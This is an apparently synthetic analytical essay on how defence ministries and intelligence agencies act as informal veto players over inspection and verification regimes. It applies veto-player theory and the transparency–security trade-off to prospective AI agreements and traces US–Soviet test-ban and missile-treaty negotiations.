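# Defence and intelligence agencies as veto players on AI transparency and verification

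## Veto players, security agencies and why inspection is hard

Governments have begun to write domestic and international rules for artificial intelligence (AI). These rules may require a state to disclose what its AI systems can do, admit inspectors, or limit military uses. Defence ministries, armed forces and intelligence services (together, the security agencies) hold much of the information and run many of the sites that these rules would cover.

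Governments that say they want safeguards on AI often exempt these same agencies from them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for instance, does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Lawyers call such a clause a national security exemption, or carve-out. It may protect secrets that the whole state has good reason to keep, or it may protect the agency's own budget, reputation and freedom from outside control. Negotiators need to know which, because inspecting without exposing a real secret requires a method that someone has to invent. A president or prime minister can overrule an agency that is only protecting itself, or offer it something in return for its consent. Political scientists have studied parts of this problem since the 1960s, mostly for missiles, warships and nuclear plants.

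### When an agency counts as a veto player

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. An ordinary American law needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, while a coalition government in Europe needs the agreement of each member party. The win-set is the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to existing policy.

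Suppose policies lie on a number line, with the existing policy at 0, and each actor accepts any proposal at least as close to its favourite outcome as the existing policy is. An actor whose favourite is 3 will accept anything between 0 and 6, and an actor whose favourite is 10 will accept anything between 0 and 20, so together they can agree on anything between 0 and 6. If a third actor whose favourite is −1 gains a veto, it will accept only outcomes between −2 and 0. The three ranges then meet only at 0, so the existing policy survives even though two of the three actors wanted to move a long way from it.

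Adding a veto player can shrink the win-set, the set of policies that could replace the existing one, but never enlarge it, so it favours the existing policy. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, called this policy stability and expected it to be greatest where veto players are numerous, far apart in their views and internally united. He took no side on whether stability is good, since that depends on whether one likes the existing policy. Most states currently admit no foreign inspectors for AI, so an agency that wants to keep them out starts with an advantage.

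*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) shows that a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the others adds no constraint. A defence ministry therefore adds one only if its preferences fall outside the range of those whose consent is already required. The paper also shows that whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can choose the outcome they like best among those every veto player would accept, which gives some power to the officials who draft the offer.

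An agency that the president or prime minister can overrule is not a veto player under Tsebelis's ordinary counting rule, which requires a formal veto. He excludes even the British House of Lords, because it can delay a law but cannot stop one, and a defence ministry has less legal power than that. Yet Tsebelis also wrote that the army can be a veto player in some societies, and that individuals in sensitive positions may act as de facto veto players. His example was the chair of the US Senate's armed services committee, who blocked the first President Bush's nomination of John Tower and President Clinton's policy on gay people in the military. Tsebelis thought such players were too idiosyncratic to include in broad comparisons between countries, where he assumed their effects would cancel out over many issues and years, but he added that anyone doing a case study must identify all of them.

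An agency with no legal right of refusal may still have an informal veto, the power to stop or reshape a policy in practice, but analysts have to demonstrate it case by case. If an analyst calls the ministry a veto player because it got its way, and then explains the outcome by the ministry's veto, the argument is circular. To avoid this, analysts need evidence of what the agency wanted that is independent of the result. Ganghof (2003) listed how to specify veto players' preferences among the problems that empirical studies in this field should treat more systematically.

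The formal structure of a state also affects how much discretion its agencies have. Tsebelis argued that where many veto players must agree to pass a new law, bureaucrats can play their political masters off against each other and interpret existing law more freely. He conceded that veto players who know this may write detailed procedures into the law to constrain bureaucrats, if they can agree on the procedures.

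### What agencies protect

Veto-player theory takes preferences as given, so it does not explain why a defence ministry and a president might want different things from the same treaty. Theories of bureaucratic politics address this by treating government policy as the result of bargaining among agencies with different interests. The best-known version is in Allison (1968), *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Most people explain foreign policy as though each state were one person with goals and a plan. Allison kept that explanation as his first model and added two others.

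In Allison's organisational model, a government is a collection of large organisations, each of which follows its own routines. Leaders choose among options these organisations have prepared, using facts the organisations have gathered. Allison recounted that during the crisis of 1962 the US Air Force classed the Soviet missiles in Cuba as mobile and so could not promise to destroy them all from the air. By the time a closer look showed that moving them would take days, the estimate had already weakened the case for an air strike and helped the case for a blockade. In this account, the Air Force influenced the decision by applying its usual categories, and nobody needs to have lied or schemed.

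In his bargaining model, individual officials with unequal power and different jobs push for different policies, and the outcome may be one that none of them intended. An official's post is a good predictor of the position the official will take.

The two models suggest different obstacles to inspection. A base commander may turn inspectors away because the security manual bars foreigners without clearance and nobody on the base has authority to waive the rule. The commander is following routine, and a new manual can fix the problem. A general who resists because the treaty would cancel a favoured weapon is bargaining, and may agree to inspection in return for something else.

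In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, published by Brookings, former Pentagon official Morton Halperin described how agencies bargain to preserve their own interests. A decision that looks like a deliberate signal to another country may be a shaky compromise among them. An agency cares first about its mission, the work that its senior people regard as its reason for existing. It also cares about its budget, though often less than outsiders suppose, because officials will sometimes give up money to keep control of their own operations. An inspector most obviously threatens that control. Agencies also use the same classification stamp for secrets that protect the country and secrets that protect the agency from questions about waste or failure.

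The main objection to this account is that leaders choose how much influence agencies have. A president appoints the heads of agencies, can dismiss them, and decides whose advice to hear. If an agency prevails, the president may have agreed with it or not cared enough to argue. Blaming bureaucratic politics can then excuse elected leaders who got what they wanted. In the standard example, Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger changed how intelligence reached the White House and bypassed the responsible departments on much of foreign policy. The theory also has not fully answered its critics. *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein's review of the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of Allison's paper, found that the book neither explained the missile crisis nor resolved some of the conceptual problems of the original.

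The objection is sound but incomplete, because overriding an agency has drawbacks. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Tallo describes leaders as choosing between control and competence. Those who put control first exclude or politicise the bureaucracy, and lose some of its technical skill and institutional memory. Verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep an agreement, needs a great deal of both. A president can recognise a foreign government against the advice of every general, but needs people who know what is in a weapons plant to write rules for inspecting it. An agency's informal veto therefore holds as long as the leader thinks the agreement is not worth the trouble of imposing it.

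### Four routes to an informal veto

An agency can raise that price in several ways, and they come into play at different stages of a negotiation.

A defence ministry can first block a proposal at clearance, when the departments with a stake in it normally approve the text before diplomats put it to another state. The ministry can withhold its approval or attach a condition that the other side is sure to reject. The head of government can settle any such dispute, but there may be dozens, and a busy leader will take up only a few. Departments settle the rest among themselves, and the ministry has to consent. Clearance also gives the ministry part of the drafter's advantage that Tsebelis described, because the leader sees only the proposals that survive.

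Control of classified information gives agencies influence at every stage. When an intelligence service warns that inspectors would learn something dangerous, the people best able to check the warning usually work for the same service. Allison's Air Force estimate shows how much can depend on how a single item is categorised, even in good faith. A leader can ask for a second opinion, but only after realising that the agency's judgement is open to question.

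Expert testimony matters once a treaty reaches a legislature. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty, so 34 can defeat it when all 100 are present. Few senators can judge for themselves whether a verification scheme is adequate, so they turn to generals and intelligence chiefs. Even visible hesitation from one of these officials gives a senator who wants to vote against the treaty a way to justify doing so. A president who foresees this may offer the official's agency a side payment, such as money or a new programme, in return for supportive testimony.

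Last, the agencies control many of the sites that inspectors would visit. Their staff control access, escort the visitors and decide what counts as a reasonable delay. Unlike the agencies' other powers, this one continues after the agreement is signed. A ministry that lost the argument over the text can still obstruct inspections on site, unless the leader keeps watching.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

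The agencies may still be right. On-site inspection, in which people enter the facility, may endanger the state that allows it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) builds a theory on this danger to explain why two rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though they could save money by doing so. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its good faith could let the other side inspect.

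Their model has two states. One may secretly build up its arms while the other watches, and they can make a deal in which the watcher grants concessions in return for restraint. A secret programme costs money and has some chance of succeeding in each period. If it succeeds, everyone learns of it at once. Until then, the watcher may detect it, with a probability that depends on how closely it can look. As an invented example, if the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in a given period and monitoring catches an unfinished programme half the time, the cheating is exposed with probability 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55 per cent. If inspectors raise the detection rate to 90 per cent, the figure becomes 91 per cent. Cheating stops being attractive once this probability, multiplied by what the cheat would lose if the deal collapsed, outweighs the expected gain from a successful programme, so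 the deal requires at least enough openness to reach that point.

Their most surprising result is that if openness had no other effect, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watcher learns of a violation immediately and can respond as it would have without a deal, so the deal leaves it no worse off and saves both sides the expense.

But inspectors may also learn where to aim, whom to recruit, or how weak the host's forces are. If they learn enough, the inspecting state would gain more by using this knowledge to attack or arm itself than by keeping the agreement. It cannot credibly promise not to, so the host limits how much it will reveal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum access needed to detect cheating does not exceed this limit. Coe and Vaynman call the conflict between these two requirements the transparency–security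 trade-off.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what the agreement limits and what else is nearby. A ban on turning existing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, into weapons would need far more intrusive inspection, in far more sensitive places, than a ban on producing the material. Production needs large, slow and conspicuous plants, while weapons work is small and quick, can pass for the testing of ordinary explosives, and might happen at any number of military bases. Ownership also matters, because inspectors learn little that is secret at a civilian firm's plant in a country with a free press but may learn a good deal at a plant run by the army.

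The evidence comes from three settings, the first of which is Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstructed visits concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces or sites of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and keeping Saddam alive, so inspectors could not examine one activity without seeing the other. Iraq had reason to fear that inspections would expose Saddam's security arrangements, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to bring down the regime. American officials mostly read the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

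Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories and conscripts were much harder to count without inspectors, whom Britain refused to accept. In a 1932 memorandum, the Admiralty warned that investigation might disclose stocks of war material that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Ministers feared that if France saw this, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

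During the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of strategic missiles in 1964 but agreed to limit them in 1972, after satellites had improved. Satellites are one of a state's "national technical means", the diplomatic term for its own tools for checking on another state from outside. Unlike the 1972 agreement, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors, and it became possible when negotiators designed inspections that revealed less.

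The arms races in these three settings account for about 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries, so the theory explains a large share of arms competition, although from few cases. It is less suited to studying agencies, because Coe and Vaynman treat each state as a single actor and measure the trade-off by what policymakers believed about it. Those beliefs came in large part from the Admiralty, the CIA and their counterparts. If an agency exaggerated the danger, the trade-off would still look severe in the archive. Coe and Vaynman hold that domestic quarrels over arms control are bitter only because the trade-off is usually severe, so that neither side will accept the monitoring that the other side's hawks demand. Yet in their own account of the 1987 treaty, the Soviet leadership came to think its military was hiding incompetence more than strength. In that case, at least,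 the military and the state differed on how much monitoring they could accept.

### Why the technology matters

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, asked which technologies make the trade-off worse. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so "dual use" alone explains little, and they split it into two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity, judging by physical features, how people develop and deploy the technology, and how quickly a civilian version can be turned into a weapon. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors must look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they see more that is unrelated to the inspection when integration is high.

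They then classified 24 technologies, some of which changed character over time, giving 29 episodes.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles (2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreements that rely on national technical means or restricted inspection (16 episodes, including warships and aircraft) |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspection (6 episodes, including nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" (5 episodes, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970) |

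The dead zone contains one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and its verification problems are notorious. Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. Inspection is necessary because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Host states can tolerate inspection because a visit to such a plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried about industrial espionage by inspectors but raised no wider military objection.

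Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet side repeatedly asked for a ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the disclosures needed for inspection would create an unacceptable risk. This argument fits the theory, but it also suited an administration that had announced a missile-defence programme a year earlier and had little wish to restrict weapons in space.

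Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because military and civilian systems look alike from outside, inspectors would need access to their inner workings, and the same algorithms may run through many forces and products. They suggest that states might do better to regulate what others do with AI than what they possess, although violations would then come to light only after the damage was done. The forecast deserves some caution because it extends the theory beyond the cases used to test it. Their data set leaves out technologies that only enhance other weapons, yet they describe AI as an enabling technology. The forecast also concerns algorithms, whereas large data centres are easier to find and count.

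### A worked example

Suppose two states are negotiating limits on AI, and inspectors' access is scored from 0 (none) to 10 (anywhere, at any time, without notice). The foreign partner needs a score of at least 5 to trust the deal. The home state's president accepts anything from 2 to 8, because below 2 the home state would learn too little about its partner and above 8 it would reveal too much about itself. The home state's defence ministry accepts at most 4. Outside these limits, each actor would rather have no agreement.

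The partner and the president could settle anywhere from 5 to 8. If the ministry has an informal veto, no agreement satisfies all three, because the partner needs at least 5 and the ministry will accept at most 4.

If military sites are exempt, the ministry has less to lose and accepts inspections up to level 7 at the remaining sites. The partner fears that forbidden work will move to the exempt sites, so it asks for at least level 6 everywhere else. A deal is now possible at level 6 or 7. If the partner is more suspicious and needs level 8, there is again no deal.

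| | Partner needs at least | President accepts | Ministry accepts at most | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sites open | 5 | 2–8 | 4 | None |
| Military sites exempt | 6 | 2–8 | 7 | 6–7 |
| Military sites exempt, more suspicious partner | 8 | 2–8 | 7 | None |

An exemption thus makes the ministry willing to tolerate more inspection, but it also leads the partner to demand more. Which effect is larger depends on Vaynman and Volpe's two properties. The ministry gains more from keeping inspectors out of its sites when the technology is widely used across the armed forces, and the partner is more afraid of what happens there when military work is hard to tell from civilian work. In the dead zone both effects are strong, so an exemption could make agreement either easier or harder.

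The exemption also means that civilian firms face more intrusive inspections so that the ministry can keep its privacy. The minimum intrusiveness of their inspections rises from 5, without the ministry's objection, to 6 with the exemption.

The president could instead offer the ministry a side payment. If that moved the ministry from 4 to 5, it would produce a deal at exactly 5, with every site open. Overruling the ministry would make any deal from 5 to 8 possible, and even the more suspicious partner could then settle at 8. The exemption is attractive mainly because it is easier for the president than fighting the ministry.

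The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, by Coe and Vaynman's account, no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. They defend this gap, arguing that Iran would have refused a deal that exposed its bases to targeting and that imperfect transparency can be enough. Critics of the deal were in effect arguing that the other side needed more transparency than the deal provided.

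### Telling agency interest from state interest

In the example, the president's limit was 8 and the ministry's was 4, but in a real dispute nobody publishes these numbers, and a ministry protecting its own interests will cite national security. Three tests help to distinguish institutional self-interest from a real security concern, though none is conclusive.

The simplest test of an agency's objection to inspection is whether other agencies of the same state disagree. If the foreign ministry, the intelligence service and the weapons laboratories all know the secret at risk and only the army thinks inspection too dangerous, the army probably has something of its own at stake. According to the memoirs and Politburo records that Coe and Vaynman cite, Soviet leaders had concluded this about their military when they overrode its objections to inspection in the 1980s. The comparison is fair only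 if the other agencies know what the objector knows, and it has to allow for their interests too, since diplomats gain from treaties. Agreement among the agencies is weaker evidence if they all rely on one agency's estimate.

An agency that wants no agreement can demand inspections so intrusive that the other side is bound to refuse, while appearing to support verification. If the other side accepts and the agency then finds objections, the demand was probably a way of blocking the talks. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place for intermediate-range missiles, and American policymakers later decided that they could not accept their own proposal. Coe and Vaynman prefer an innocent explanation, that people think harder about foreign inspectors in their own factories once the visit becomes likely. To decide between these explanations, it would help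 to know whether anyone had studied the risks at home before making the demand, and whether the agency then offered something narrower or simply withdrew.

The missile treaty of 1987 again offers a standard for judging whether the exemption is wider than the secret requires. Inspectors needed to know whether missiles leaving a Soviet factory were of the banned type, and the Soviet side wanted to hide the design of the permitted missiles made in the same place. American negotiators devised a sensor that could detect the banned type without revealing the permitted design. Chemical inspectors later worked under rules for managed access, which let a host shield secrets unrelated to compliance. If a similar device or rule would protect the secret and the agency still insists on closing the whole site, the secret does not explain the exemption. Outsiders seldom know exactly what the secret is,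 so they have to compare the exemption with what the same state has accepted elsewhere. A government that admits foreign inspectors to a missile factory needs to justify exempting every computer its defence ministry owns.

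## Nuclear inspections between the United States and the Soviet Union

American and Soviet officials began arguing about foreign inspectors in the 1950s, but inspectors did not reach the other side's missile sites until 1988. Historians can now read many of the internal papers, so they can compare the reasons agencies gave for their positions on inspection with what they wanted from the treaty.

### The test ban talks

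In the autumn of 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons and opened talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, use declassified papers to trace the argument over a ban inside the American government. Fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed the public in many countries, and President Eisenhower wanted to improve America's image. But the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for building American nuclear weapons, wanted to keep testing.

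Scientists from both sides had met that summer to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They proposed 170 monitoring posts, which would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. An explosion in the air leaves radioactive debris that drifts across borders, but an underground explosion mainly shakes the ground, and the seismographs of the time often could not distinguish it from a small earthquake. A team would then have to inspect the site. The scientists did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send a team.

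The United States held a last series of underground tests before the halt. The Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear programmes studied the recordings and concluded that far more earthquakes would resemble bomb tests than the scientists had assumed, so a ban would need many more inspections. The president's science advisers announced this in January 1959. Soviet officials rightly challenged the numbers, because the Air Force had badly overestimated how often small earthquakes struck the Soviet Union. Some of its own scientists had doubts, but the work was so classified that the error went uncorrected for several years. Nothing in the record suggests bad faith. As with the Air Force's estimate of the Cuban missiles, an agency's mistake influenced policy because few outsiders could check it.

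The weapons laboratories disagreed about whether a cheat could muffle an underground explosion. Edward Teller, who directed the laboratory at Livermore, argued that it was possible. The usual method, called decoupling, is to set off the bomb in a large cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. Carson Mark of Los Alamos, the other main design laboratory, took the opposite view. Teller also told officials that Livermore was especially interested in developing small weapons, and he asked for a treaty that would permit tests too small for the monitoring system to detect. Hans Bethe, a physicist who advised Eisenhower, thought better small weapons were possible but not very important, since the United States already had weapons of "every type in every yield". Bethe and Mark knew the technical secrets as well as Teller did, so secret knowledge does not explain their disagreement.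 Teller may have been sincere, but his laboratory had more to lose from a ban on small tests.

John McCone, who took over the Atomic Energy Commission in 1958, proposed banning tests in the atmosphere while allowing them underground until the two sides agreed on verification. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, rejected this in January 1959 because the Soviet Union could then walk out and leave Washington with the blame. But in April, Eisenhower offered Khrushchev something close to McCone's plan. Khrushchev turned it down, though the 1963 treaty had much the same scope. In June 1959, officials estimated that 100 inspections a year would give a high probability of catching violations, but McCone thought 100 was not quite enough.

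### Three inspections or seven

Under President Kennedy, the number of inspections the United States sought each year fell from 20 to between eight and ten. Khrushchev would accept two or three. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of the diplomatic record, the Soviet side believed in late 1962 that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The conversations were informal and took place without an interpreter. On 1 April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed seven inspections and seven automatic seismic stations, according to an official history of the American arms control agency in the LBJ Library (2025). Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer.

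The original figure of 20 inspections came from the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such tremors a year. If five of the hundred were secret tests, inspectors chose sites at random, and a visit to a test site always exposed the test, 20 inspections would find at least one test about 68 per cent of the time, seven about 31 per cent, and three about 14 per cent. Real inspectors would do better, because they could use seismic records and intelligence to choose the most suspicious events. The Air Force's error mattered here too, because a given number of inspections covers a larger share of the tremors when there are fewer of them.

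These percentages do not show how much risk of exposure would deter a government from cheating. The top secret *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Gilpatric)*, sent to the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1963, explained that a system might identify three tests out of four, but that whether this would deter a cheat "requires a separate judgment". That judgement depended on political and military matters such as how much the cheat stood to gain. Officials had argued over the same point in March 1959, when the acting secretary of state reported that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". McCone took this for a change of approach and was uneasy about it, but other officials at the meeting replied that the United States had reasoned this way all along.

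*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarises the central argument of Nancy Gallagher's history of the test ban negotiations, *The Politics of Verification*. Technical evidence limits the range of plausible answers, and political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. Decoupling, or muffling a nuclear test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, was a real possibility, but its practical value depended on the geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity, and the other traces that digging would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed the difficulties. Daley expects a similar dispute over how large a secret AI training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how soon.

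How much verification is adequate is a political judgement, but some standards are more reasonable than others. Seven inspections would have caught more cheating than three. Still, an agency that can persuade others to adopt a very high standard of proof has an informal veto.

### What the Joint Chiefs obtained

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had objections to a test ban that neither seven nor twenty inspections would have met. In an April 1963 memorandum to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, they wrote that they did not oppose a "fully effective" ban in principle (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1963). But they opposed any ban that did not set a size below which the United States could legally test, because the Soviet Union could carry out small tests in secret while the United States complied. They added that the United States could keep its superiority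 only through an energetic programme of testing "in all environments".

McNamara disagreed because he believed the country was at greater risk without a test ban than with one. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff had already complained to the Chiefs' chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, that the Chiefs' arms control studies carried so many conditions that the Soviet Union could not have accepted the results. But Kennedy needed the Chiefs' support to get a treaty through the Senate. Burr and Montford judge that hostile testimony from the Chiefs would have doomed it.

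It is less clear whether the Chiefs prevented the comprehensive ban. Kennedy's lowest figure was five inspections and Khrushchev's highest was three, so they had not agreed even before the Chiefs testified. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. Kennedy might have gone lower if he had not feared the Senate, but Khrushchev's refusal was enough to prevent a deal.

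By July the negotiators were turning to a partial ban, which would leave underground tests legal and need no inspectors. In a second memorandum to McNamara, the Chiefs called this "militarily disadvantageous" and listed ways the Soviet Union could cheat, such as an occasional explosion of up to 20 kilotons high above a remote part of the southern hemisphere (*Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963)). Yet they preferred a partial ban to the comprehensive one, noting that underground testing could keep the weapons laboratories active and retain key scientists. They also dropped their demand for a legal threshold because a threshold would make the treaty too complicated, though they accepted that dropping it left room for secret tests.

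Between April and July, the possibility of undetected cheating went from a decisive objection to a tolerable one. The main difference was that the United States could continue to test. The Chiefs argued openly that secret Soviet tests were worth less if American laboratories could keep up by testing legally. This is a respectable military argument, and it concerns the state's security as well as the Chiefs' own programmes, but it also shows that better inspection would not have satisfied them. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later negotiations over nuclear testing, made the harsher charge that opponents of a ban had misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring so that testing could continue.

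The Chiefs timed their final review to the Senate's hearings, as Taylor told Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, in July (*Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27* (1963)). They then gave their support on four conditions, known as safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2009 report for American legislators, prints the text. The government had to

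- carry out "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests;
- maintain modern weapons laboratories that would attract and keep good scientists;
- stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly;
- improve its ability to detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Two of these repeat criteria from the July memorandum almost exactly, so the Chiefs had settled on them before a treaty existed. On 10 September Kennedy promised the Senate's leaders in writing that he would meet the conditions. The promise helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. According to Gilpatric's letter, the Pentagon was preparing more underground tests to meet the conditions, including larger ones, and planned new seismic stations. In October the Atomic Energy Commission wrote to a senator about additional funds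 for its weapons programme, as a congressional hearing record shows.

These were side payments. Better detection made the treaty easier to verify and would have been useful whoever had asked for it, but the promise of aggressive testing worked against one of the treaty's purposes. The partial ban ended most of the fallout, while the arms competition continued through underground testing. In 1971 a Pentagon official credited underground tests since 1963 with making the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles possible, or at least far more effective.

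### The treaty the Senate rejected

American governments continued to buy support this way. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that arms control in the United States needs the endorsement of military leaders, which usually has to be bought with funding for other weapons. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington, who had been the first secretary of the Air Force, complained that the government was using arms talks to "sandbag" Congress into heavy additional spending.

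The Chiefs, who were responsible for American weapons, continued to oppose a comprehensive ban for some years. In March 1977 they advised that a ban was not then in the country's interest, partly because it might affect military capabilities (*Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980)). The secretary of state and the head of the arms control agency were more concerned with countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. In 1978 the two told President Carter that a ban was central to stopping the spread of those weapons, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

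By the 1990s the Joint Chiefs of Staff had less to lose from a test ban. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992, and Congress had created a programme to maintain the weapons and the expertise behind them. When President Clinton backed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, he attached six safeguards, including this maintenance programme and the ability to resume testing. General Henry Shelton, the Chiefs' chairman, told the Senate in 1999 that the Chiefs supported the treaty "with the safeguards package".

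The Senate rejected the treaty anyway, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, far short of the two thirds it needed. According to Corden, the hearings were hurried, and senators worried that the United States might not be able to detect cheating or to maintain its weapons without testing. The directors of the weapons laboratories could not guarantee that the new programme would replace testing. Most Republicans were also reluctant to give Clinton a victory. The Chiefs could have done great damage to a treaty by opposing it, but their support was not enough to win over senators who had other reasons to vote against it.

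Agencies and presidents do not always take the sides they took in 1963. In November 2025 President Trump called for new nuclear tests, but his energy secretary, whose department runs the weapons laboratories, took a different position. The CIA director publicly supported Trump's claim that Russia and China were testing in secret, according to press reports cited in *Proceedings December 2025* (2026).

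### The retreat from inspection anywhere

In the test ban talks, the United States asked for inspectors and the Soviet Union refused them, so American agencies could demand access without thinking much about Soviet inspectors visiting American sites. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviets would refuse and take the blame.

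This confidence caused trouble in the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, which both sides had aimed at targets in and around Europe. In 1981 Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, persuaded President Reagan to propose abolishing the whole class. Perkovich cites this as a case of a hawkish government needing to appear interested in arms control so that Congress would pay for new missiles. The United States also asked to inspect almost any missile-related facility at any time. The talks broke down in 1983.

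After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, Soviet negotiators began to accept inspections. In April 1987 Gorbachev proposed highly intrusive inspections to George Shultz, the American secretary of state. Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet delegation, pointed out that the Americans wanted to post inspectors at the gates of missile factories, whereas the Soviet Union would let them inside. Some of this may have been bluff, but internal papers show that Soviet officials had been preparing serious proposals since 1986.

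American officials now had to consider the prospect of Soviet inspectors in their own factories. Opponents nicknamed the American plan "Fruit Loops" because they thought its terms would let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. Inspectors might also have learned about stealth aircraft, advanced radar and defence contractors' manufacturing methods, so both military and trade secrets were at stake. David Aaron, a former White House official, wrote in a newspaper article in October 1987 that the CIA wanted to do away with on-site inspection altogether. The hardest disputes in the last weeks of the talks were about verification, including the American wish to keep Soviet inspectors out of some sites.

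The treaty of December 1987 allowed visits to listed sites and permanent monitoring at the gates of one factory on each side, rather than access to almost anywhere. The Soviet factory was at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and the American one was a plant in Utah owned by the contractor Hercules.

In late 1983, after the first talks had failed, the office of the secretary of defence asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor a factory's gates. Engineers worked on specific designs from 1986 and built a full-scale demonstration site. The Pentagon was therefore preparing a narrower method before the Soviet Union accepted the broad inspections that the United States had demanded, which suggests that the demand was not simply an attempt to block a deal. It was at least careless, because officials had not worked out what it would mean at home. The retreat looks more like a response to a genuine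 danger, since American officials returned with a plan that would work rather than abandoning inspection.

Soviet officials were also wary of the X-ray sensor the Americans had devised for the gates at Votkinsk. It measured a missile's second stage, where the banned and permitted types differed, and Soviet officials later complained that its images covered several centimetres more of the missile than the rules allowed.

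### Soviet secrecy at home

The Soviet armed forces had long kept information from their own diplomats as well as from foreigners. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, the American delegation supplied most of the figures on Soviet weapons, and the Soviet side negotiated from them. John Newhouse's history of the talks, *Cold Dawn* (1973), reports that General Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked him not to discuss such details in front of the Soviet civilians, because they were matters for the military. When the Soviet Union handed over figures on its own forces later in the 1970s, its chief negotiator said that doing so had repealed four hundred years of Russian history.

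A foreign ministry that must learn about its own country's missiles from the other side cannot easily challenge a general who warns that inspectors would see too much. Gorbachev's government ended the military's control over the facts partly by having other agencies examine the risk of inspections, and they concluded that earlier fears had been exaggerated. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". He was talking about conventional forces rather than missiles, and the political leaders overruled him.

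Akhromeev's worry was partly about security, since an enemy that learns of a weak division knows where to attack. Khrushchev had given a similar reason for keeping inspectors out in the 1960s. But Gorbachev saw an advantage in the inspections that the generals thought dangerous, because he could use foreign inspectors to learn more about his own military. Agencies that had studied the same question did not share the generals' alarm. Of the three cases, this is the clearest one in which an agency's interest differed from the state's. Even here, the military lost only after the head of government decided to confront it.

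### Cruise missiles at sea

The US Navy did better in the negotiations on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two countries signed in July 1991. It was putting Tomahawk cruise missiles on surface ships and attack submarines. Some of the missiles had nuclear warheads and others had conventional ones, and an observer could not tell them apart from the outside. The Soviet Union wanted to limit the nuclear version, and in December 1987 the two governments agreed to look for a way to do so.

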